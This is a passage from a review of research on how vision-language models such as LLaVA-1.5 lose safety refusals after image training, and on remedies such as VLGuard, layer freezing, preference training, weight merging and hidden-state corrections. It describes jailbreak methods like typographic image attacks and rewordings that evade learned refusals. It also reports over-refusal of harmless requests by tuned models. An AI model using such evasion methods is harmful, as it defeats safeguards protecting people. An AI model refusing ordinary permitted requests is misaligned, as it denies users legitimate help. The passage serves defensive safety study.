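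*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) later found no benefit from removing harmful training examples. Chen and colleagues screened the data for both stages of LLaVA-1.5 training with a version of Llama-Guard that also examines images. After retraining on the remaining data, the 7B model's attack success rate on harmful requests with images was 65.7%, compared with 64.3% before. On FigStep, which puts the request inside a picture, the rate stayed at 62%, whereas it had fallen from 88.8% to 72.6%, as graded by Llama-Guard, when Zong and colleagues cleaned the data. Chen and colleagues tested only prompts with images, so their result does not contradict the partial recovery on plain text. Still, harmful training examples now look like a minor cause of the loss at most.

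### How VLGuard works

Since cleaning the data was not enough, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard to teach refusals directly. Its training set has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful and 1,023 harmless, taken from existing collections of private photographs, hateful and political memes, dangerous objects and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4 with vision sorted the images and wrote the text. Each harmful image has one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem, while each harmless image has an ordinary question with an answer and a harmful question with a refusal. One harmless photograph, for example, comes with a question about a woman's expression and a request for personal details about the people shown. In total, the training set has about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs, two thirds of them refusals.

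VLGuard can be used during or after visual instruction tuning. Mixed training adds it to the ordinary tuning data, where it makes up about 0.3% of the total for LLaVA-1.5. Post-hoc training briefly fine-tunes a finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, which takes less than an hour on two A100 GPUs for the 7B LLaVA-1.5.

The next table gives the percentage of requests answered before and after. The last two columns come from VLGuard's test set of 1,000 additional images.

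| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with jailbreak | XSTest, harmless | FigStep | Harmful question, harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 |
| with VLGuard, mixed | 0.19 | 10.58 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| with VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.00 | 13.08 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04 | 22.50 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
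| with VLGuard, mixed | 0.00 | 5.10 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| with VLGuard, post-hoc | 3.00 | 4.81 | 81.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 12.4 |

Tuning on VLGuard made LLaVA-1.5 more resistant to the jailbreak than the original Vicuna. The jailbreak worked on 69% of requests to Vicuna but only 11% to 13% of requests to the tuned LLaVA-1.5, which also answered more harmless questions than Vicuna. Human judges who compared replies to 30 harmless requests preferred the tuned 7B model about half the time, so they saw no general drop in quality.

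Mixing ordinary examples into post-hoc training reduces refusals of harmless questions. After training on VLGuard alone, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own data raised this to 80.8%, and adding 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples instead raised it to 81.1%. In another experiment, the researchers left out all the privacy-related examples, and the tuned model still refused every privacy-related harmful image in the test. Either it had learned a broad idea of harm or it had learned to refuse many kinds of image.

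### Can text-only safety data protect image inputs?

Zong and colleagues also tuned LLaVA-1.5 on an existing text-only safety dataset, with the same 5,000 ordinary examples. On text, the AdvBench rate fell to zero. But the model still answered 87% of FigStep requests, down from 90.4%, and 85% of harmful questions about harmless images. They concluded that safety training has to include images.

Other groups have had better results with text-only data. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 13B LLaVA-1.5 on a different text-only dataset, and its FigStep rate fell from 50.0% to 3.6%. The same method lowered InternVL2.5's rate only from 38.8% to 30.6%. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used text for unlearning, which trains a model to lose a behaviour. Attack success fell below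 8% both for text and for images with text, and adding images to the training brought no further benefit.

Some of this success may be an artefact of the tests. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that text prompts often reveal the danger in the image, so text-only defences seem to match those that use images. This problem does not affect FigStep, because its typed text is harmless. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports that unlearning transfers better from text to images than the other way round, but that the resulting safety is often shallow. Text-only data can evidently protect image inputs in some cases. Nobody has yet explained why it worked in one LLaVA-1.5 experiment and failed in another, though the two differed in model size, safety data and grader.

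### What the refusals teach

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested which components of VLGuard mattered. They replaced its images with random harmless ones, shortened its explanations to a one-sentence refusal, and removed the harmless questions. In each case, the tuned LLaVA-1.5 still refused every FigStep request.

Wang and colleagues then dropped the harmful content altogether. They replaced the answers to 2,000 ordinary questions about medical images with refusals and mixed these with 5,000 normal examples. After this training, the 7B model's FigStep rate fell from 100% to 0.2%, and it still answered 90.4% of the harmless XSTest questions. Refusals made up 29% of the training data, so a model that had only learned to refuse at random would have refused about 29% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers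 conclude that visual instruction tuning leaves the model's knowledge of harm intact but creates a "compliance bias", because nearly every training example shows the model complying. The steady d′ values on XSTest fit this account.

Harmful examples do seem to teach something when refusals are rare. The medical refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful text questions only from 75.5% to 82%, while VLGuard raised it to 96.5%. In the full LLaVA-1.5 training, FigStep attacks still succeeded 99.8% of the time when refusals of harmless requests made up 5% of the data, whereas VLGuard stopped them with only 0.3% of the data.

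Chen and colleagues argue that part of what VLGuard teaches is superficial. Its harmful and harmless questions tend to differ in incidental wording, and the tuned models learned to rely on those differences. The mixed-training version of the 7B LLaVA-1.5 answered 0.2% of VLGuard's harmful test requests as written, but 55% when the researchers tried up to three small rewordings that kept the meaning. One small rewording also raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4.5% to 91.8%. The number of attempts does not explain the tuned model's higher answer rate, because rewordings without the telltale feature had little effect on it. Extra attempts do help any attacker, and the untuned model's rate also rose, from 64% to 90%.

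Their alternative is a form of unlearning that pushes the model's internal representation of harmful requests towards random values. It resisted the reworded requests much better, with an attack success rate of 10.2%. However, 94% of the unlearned model's replies to the original harmful requests were irrelevant text, and fewer than 5% were refusals. A grader that checked only for refusal phrases, as in the VLGuard study, would have counted nearly all of these replies as successful attacks.

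Ding and colleagues found other side effects in newer models. After post-hoc training on VLGuard, Qwen2-VL's score on a test with several images per question fell from 62.9 to 45.8. They also used MSSBench, in which the same harmless-looking request is safe with one image and dangerous with another. The tuned model handled 62% of the dangerous cases correctly, up from 5%, but its accuracy on the safe ones fell from 99% to 64%. It refused 42% of the safe requests when they came with a blank white image and 18% when they came with no image, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse requests just because they included an image.

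Ding and colleagues' own figures are evidence against their further claim that the improvement on dangerous cases does not come from recognising harmful intent. If the model ignored the situation when deciding whether to refuse, its accuracies on safe and dangerous cases would add up to about 100. They add up to 126, compared with 104 before tuning. The training mix may also have contributed to the over-refusal. Ordinary examples made up 33% of Ding and colleagues' VLGuard training data, roughly their share of the dataset itself, compared with about 75% in the post-hoc mixture that Zong and colleagues recommend.

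When Ding and colleagues replaced VLGuard's refusals with answers that contain reasoning about the image, followed by a safe response, Qwen2-VL recovered most of its lost skill. It handled 91% of the safe cases correctly, but only 23% of the dangerous ones.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) found that VLGuard lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average attack success rate over three tests from 38.8% to 14.4%. The model then refused 9% of harmless requests on a general test of image skills, and three other models refused between 11% and 13%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna et al., 2026) cites another group's finding that VLGuard raised refusals by the reasoning version of the same Qwen model from 21% to 95% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests designed to provoke over-refusal.

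Refusals may also depend on the form of the answer. Shayegani and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B harmful questions about pictures and then asked it to mark the answer by drawing a box on the picture. It refused 78% of the questions but only 10% of the box requests. After training on refusals of the questions alone, it refused 87% of the questions and 2% of the box requests. After training on refusals of the box requests instead, it refused more than 94% of both.

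## Safety loss without harmful training data: the Llama 2 Chat experiment

Removing harmful examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data restored only part of its lost safety in one study and none in another. Lee and colleagues tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which was safer to begin with than LLaVA-1.5's backbone, would also lose safety when tuned on data without harmful examples.

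The researchers filtered the data for both stages of the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. They used Llama-Guard 3 to check the questions and answers and an image classifier to detect "not safe for work" pictures, then dropped every example that either one flagged. They trained the model on the rest and tested its safety every 400 updates, using Llama-Guard 3 again to grade its replies to harmful requests.

| Test (%) | Llama 2 Chat | After visual instruction tuning |
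|---|---|---|
| Attack success, SorryBench | 6.5 | 26.2 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Attack success, text average | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| Attack success, image average | – | 96.2 |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 68.0 | 19.6 |
| Text skills, average of seven tests | 51.4 | 51.4 |

SorryBench consists mostly of plainly worded harmful requests, while WildJailbreak uses jailbreak tactics. The text average gives WildJailbreak nearly eight times the weight of SorryBench, so most of the 44-point rise comes from weaker resistance to jailbreaks. The rate on SorryBench still quadrupled. The 96.2% score on image attacks is not in itself evidence of forgetting, because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

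The size of the fall in over-refusal is less certain. Zong and colleagues found that the same Llama 2 Chat refused about 32% of the harmless XSTest questions, not 68%. Lee and colleagues also describe their grading of refusals once as a keyword search and once as a judgement by GPT-4. Both groups still found that the model refused fewer harmless questions after image training.

Text skills held up well. Three of the seven scores rose and four fell, none by more than 2 points. However, the tests do not cover programming or following formatting instructions, where other vision-language models lost the most.

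The experiment shows that a model can lose its refusals without training on obviously harmful examples. It does not show how much the filtering helped, because Lee and colleagues did not train another Llama model on the unfiltered data. Llama-Guard misses some harmful text, and the image classifier may miss pictures of weapons or drugs. The training was also harsher than the standard recipe because it used batches of 64 examples instead of 128, which meant about twice as many updates at the same learning rate.

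Lee and colleagues report the same pattern for Vicuna, whose attack success rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. But all four of their scores for the Vicuna-based model are identical to their scores for the public LLaVA-1.5, whose developers did not filter the data this way. If both sets of scores come from the same model, the Vicuna result is not evidence about the effect of filtering.

### Safety layers

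In 2024, Shen Li and colleagues proposed that certain middle layers of a language model, which they called safety layers, are important for recognising and refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues adopted Li and colleagues' estimate that these are layers 6 to 14 in Llama 2 Chat, which has 32 layers numbered from 0.

Each layer turns its input into a new vector, called the hidden state, and passes it on. Lee and colleagues gave the same harmful text questions to the backbone and to the vision-language model at several points in its training. They took the hidden state at the last token and computed the cosine similarity for each layer:

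s = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the vector from the backbone and h′ is the vector from the vision-language model. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. It fell as training went on.

These scores are weak evidence that changes in the safety layers caused the loss. Changes accumulate from layer to layer, and the deepest layers changed more than the safety layers did. A model that has begun to answer harmful questions must also differ internally from one that refuses them, whatever the cause.

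The freezing test is stronger because it changes one thing and measures the result. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen:

| Result (%) | No layers frozen | Layers 0–5 frozen | Layers 6–14 frozen | Layers 15–31 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, text | 58.6 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
| Attack success, images | 97.3 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Harmless questions refused | 25.1 | 21.3 | 27.4 | 26.1 |
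| Image skill | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only freeze that made the model safer. Freezing the 17 upper layers did not, so the benefit does not come simply from keeping more weights fixed. Refusals of harmless questions rose by only about 2 points, so a general reluctance to answer does not explain the benefit either.

Still, the text rate of 41.3% is far above the backbone's 10.4%. Freezing the safety layers prevented about a third of the loss, or somewhat less if the unfrozen model's rate is 54.4%, as in the main results, rather than 58.6%. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the two figures differ. The protection may have been incomplete partly because the frozen layers receive altered inputs from the layers below. The rate with images hardly changed, and the researchers suggest that the safety knowledge in these layers is mostly about text.

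### Comparing the remedies

Lee and colleagues tried VLGuard both mixed into visual instruction tuning and as a separate stage afterwards.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Because Llama 2 Chat had already gone through preference training, they used Tulu 2, a model with the same architecture but only supervised training. One set of preference pairs, SafeRLHF, was text-only and the other, SPA-VL, included images.

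| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless questions refused | Image skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, no safety training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Weight merge, 4:6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 61.6 |
| Tulu-based, no safety training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Text-only preference pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
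| Preference pairs with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Mixing in VLGuard nearly eliminated successful image attacks on average, but most of the text loss remained. Attacks still succeeded 39.5% of the time on SIUO, a test in which a harmless picture and a harmless request are dangerous in combination.

Training on VLGuard afterwards improved safety on both text and images, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. Zong and colleagues recommend adding ordinary examples at this stage. Lee and colleagues do not mention doing so, and if they left them out, that could explain much of the over-refusal.

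The apparent collapse in image skill comes largely from one test, MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Each MME question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50. A score of 2 probably means the model refused or answered in a form the grader did not accept. The other two scores fell much less, from 65.3 to 60.1 on MMBench and from 67.1 to 64.3 on SEED-Bench.

The preference pairs with images made both text and image attacks less successful, but the text-only pairs did little against image attacks. Yang and colleagues, who train on threat-related images, also found that a text-only version of their training did not carry over to image attacks. In their experiments, training on both text and images left attack success 4 to 7 points higher than training on images alone.

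Lee and colleagues favour weight merging. Their merged model is 40% the model trained on VLGuard afterwards and 60% a copy of the vision-language model that had received extra training in conversation. They chose this 4:6 ratio with a score that gives safety and image skill equal weight:

score = ½ [100 − ½(text attack success + image attack success) + image skill]

The merged model's score is ½ [100 − ½(0.31 + 0.72) + 61.6], or 80.5. The score does not measure over-refusal, and the researchers chose the ratio using the same tests they report.

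Repeating the merge with Vicuna gave an over-refusal rate of 31.1%, far below the safety-trained parent's 92.8%. But image skill was only 49.4, compared with 61.9 for the conversational parent. Both parents come from the vision-language model, not directly from the backbone, so merging mainly preserves the refusals learned from VLGuard. It does not restore the original ones, as merging with the backbone might.

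Lee and colleagues also argue that safety training and image training pull a model in different directions. On harmful questions, the VLGuard-trained model's hidden states moved well away from those of the vision-language model, while extra conversation training barely changed them. We would expect this difference whenever one model has learned to refuse those questions and the other still answers them, so it does not show that the two goals conflict. The success of the Llama merge suggests that they can coexist.

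### What an attached image does

Another explanation is that the weights still encode refusal behavior, but an attached image shifts the hidden states so that a harmful request no longer triggers it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests paired with harmless pictures. The requests make sense without the pictures, so they could give the same model each request with and without an image.

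The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe replies to 61.53% of the requests with their pictures, 56.87% with a blank image and 1.91% with no image. The content of the picture therefore mattered little. In a plot of the model's hidden states, prompts with images formed a separate cluster from prompts without them.

Their remedy, called CMRM, corrects the hidden states while the model is running and needs no training:

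h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the hidden state with the real image, h_t is the state for the same request without an image, and h_c is the state with a meaningless image. With α = 1, the result is the text-only state plus what the real image adds beyond a meaningless one. If one entry in these vectors were 6 with the real image, 5 with the meaningless image and 2 with text alone, the corrected value would be 6 + (2 − 5) = 3.

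The unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15% with a separate correction for each request. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by about 2 points. Neither test contains harmless requests that look harmful, so the effect on over-refusal is unclear.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) describes a similar correction, ShiftDC. ShiftDC raised the models' ability to classify requests with images as safe or unsafe to the level they reached on text, and LLaVA-1.5's scores on image tests barely changed.

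Some corrections of this kind do more than cancel the effect of the image. In *VLM-Guard*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pushed the hidden states of apparently harmful requests further in a direction associated with refusal. LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate fell from 34% to 6% with a blank image and from 15% to 4% on text alone. Because the method strengthened refusals in general, its success is weaker evidence that the image was the problem.

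### Weighing the two explanations

Llama 2 Chat's attack success on text prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. This is evidence against the image shift as a full explanation of the safety loss, because those prompts contained no images. Changed weights must have caused the rise. The benefit of freezing layers 6 to 14 also suggests that weight changes contribute to the safety loss.

LLaVA-1.5 went from 1.91% to 56.87% when Liu, Shang and colleagues added a blank image. The weights were the same in both cases, so changed weights alone cannot explain the increase. The comparison also doesn't measure any safety loss that image training had already caused. The researchers treat LLaVA-1.5 without an image as its own backbone, but visual instruction tuning had already changed those weights. To detect such a loss, they would have had to test the original Vicuna.

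The choice of prompts affects which explanation looks stronger. LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe replies to 1.91% of the VLSafe requests without an image, but to 58.7% of the text requests that Lee and colleagues used, most of which were jailbreaks. The graders also differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model still refuses many plain requests and has lost much of its resistance to disguised ones.

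Both effects probably operate together. This would explain why freezing the safety layers helped on text but did little for images. It would also explain why VLGuard's refusals, which the model learned only with an image present, transferred poorly to text when mixed into the main training.

The shift may also help explain why text-only safety data protected LLaVA-1.5 from image attacks in one study but not in another. Ding and colleagues, whose data did protect the model, describe pairing text-only training examples with an all-black image. If so, their model was trained to refuse in the shifted state that an image produces, even though the image itself was uninformative.

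### Images or ordinary fine-tuning?

Lee and colleagues attribute the safety loss to adapting a language model to images. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of this adaptation from that of ordinary fine-tuning, because it did not include a copy of Llama 2 Chat trained on the same instructions without images.

Training on text alone can weaken refusals. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, two ordinary text datasets weakened Llama 2 Chat's refusals nearly as much as LLaVA's image conversations did. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success for Llama 2 and Mistral after training on school arithmetic, sentiment classification or code. But these datasets differ in much more than whether they contain images.

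No matched comparison of how image and text training affect refusals seems to exist. The closest one is for audio. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) trained audio models on harmless recordings and, as a control, on transcripts of the same recordings, with the same LoRA settings and number of steps. The difference between the effects of audio and text training depended on the model's architecture.

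In the audio study, Roh and colleagues ranked harmless recordings by how close their content was to harmful requests. Training Kimi-Audio on the closest quarter raised its attack success rate from 4.6% to 87.1%, while training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%. A filter like the one Lee and colleagues used removes harmful examples but leaves harmless ones that resemble them. Roh and colleagues also found that the trained models still detected harmful content internally but no longer acted on it.

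Text-only tests can also miss damage from image training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on racist replies to photographs of faces. They then scored its answers to unrelated prompts from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or biased behaviour. With a small LoRA adapter of rank 8, the model scored 39.1 on prompts with images but only 1.2 on text-only prompts. At rank 128, the scores were 70.7 and 41.2. The two sets of prompts were different, which may account for some of the gap. Unlike the Llama experiment, this one used harmful training data.

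### Refusals in newer models

Adding an image does not always make newer models refuse less often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave models the same requests with and without a blank image. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that four commercial models refused, first without the image and then with it.

| Model | Neutral requests | Requests that look harmful |
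|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

The blank image also lowered attack success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. It made the open model Qwen3-VL-8B about 30 points more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, so a company's external filters cannot be the whole cause. Padding the text to the same length as the image did not have this effect. Other open models showed no change or became less likely to refuse such requests.

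In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) offer a possible mechanism. They computed a refusal direction from text alone by subtracting the average hidden state for requests a model accepts from the average for requests it refuses. Strengthening this direction in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 generally made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. Some of what the models had learned about refusing text therefore carried over to images.

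But both safe and unsafe images moved the hidden states along the refusal direction. At one layer of Gemma 3, strengthening the direction made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average hidden state for randomly coloured images separated safe images from unsafe ones much better. As in LLaVA-1.5, the mere presence of an image obscures the signal of harm, but in these models it shifts the hidden states towards refusal.

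Refusals in newer models still seem to depend mainly on text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models from 2025 and 2026 and found 48 to 130 neurons (single numerical features inside a layer) in each that contribute to refusing harmful text. Holding these neurons at their average values for safe requests lowered refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. When the request was neutral and only the image was harmful, refusals fell by 20 points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect on new images.

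Most of the ten models refused over 90% of the harmful requests without an image, and adding a harmful picture usually changed the refusal rate little. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%, while for Qwen3-VL-2B it rose from 85.6% to 95.6%. These rates overstate the models' general safety because Li and colleagues selected requests that models tend to refuse in text. They also did not test the backbones, and there seems to be no published comparison of refusals before and after image training for models of this generation. A newer model may refuse reliably because image training did little harm, or because its developers repaired the damage with further safety training.
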